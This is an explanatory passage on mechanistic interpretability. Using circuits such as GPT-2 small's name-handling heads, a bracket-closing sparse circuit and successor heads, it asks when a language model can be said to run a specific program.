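Whether the compressed version is still the same program depends on the level of detail. Both versions calculate a position and use it to move the number, so a description in those terms fits both. But it would be wrong to say that the compressed version has a separate direction for each position. The claim that GPT-2 small "removes repeated names" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could correctly describe the overall steps but not how the model carries them out.

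One of the sparse circuits closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. An engineer would instead keep a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket.

On short lists, both methods give the same answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. Among 100 tokens, the average is only 0.02, and the model closes just one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close two lists when only one was open, by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Longer lists also made dense models of similar ability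 close one list instead of two, which suggests that those models use a related method.

A correct prediction about an unusual input is much better evidence than a high score on ordinary ones, because a rival program would have led to a different prediction. But a failure can have several causes, so researchers also need to test the program's intermediate steps. If a model runs a program, each of the program's variables should be stored in some part of the model, and changing that part should have the same effect as changing the variable. *InterpBench* trains its models to meet this standard, and also penalizes them when parts with no counterpart in the program affect the answer.

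By these standards, the evidence that GPT-2 small runs the three-line program is mixed. The program has a variable for the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads carry something much like it, since changing their output can reverse the model's choice of name. But that choice also depends on the object in the sentence, which the program doesn't mention. The program therefore describes one important step correctly but is incomplete.

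A lookup table and an "add one" program give identical answers for every item in the succession test, so the successor score can't distinguish them, but swapping parts of the representation can. If a representation combines the index of "February" with the sequence of "Friday", a program that adds one should return "Wednesday", whereas a table of whole tokens has no entry for the combination. The swaps by Gould and colleagues mostly gave the right successor, which supports "add one". With Roman numerals, however, the head often moved to the next index in the wrong sequence, a mistake that a program with separate variables for index and sequence would never make.
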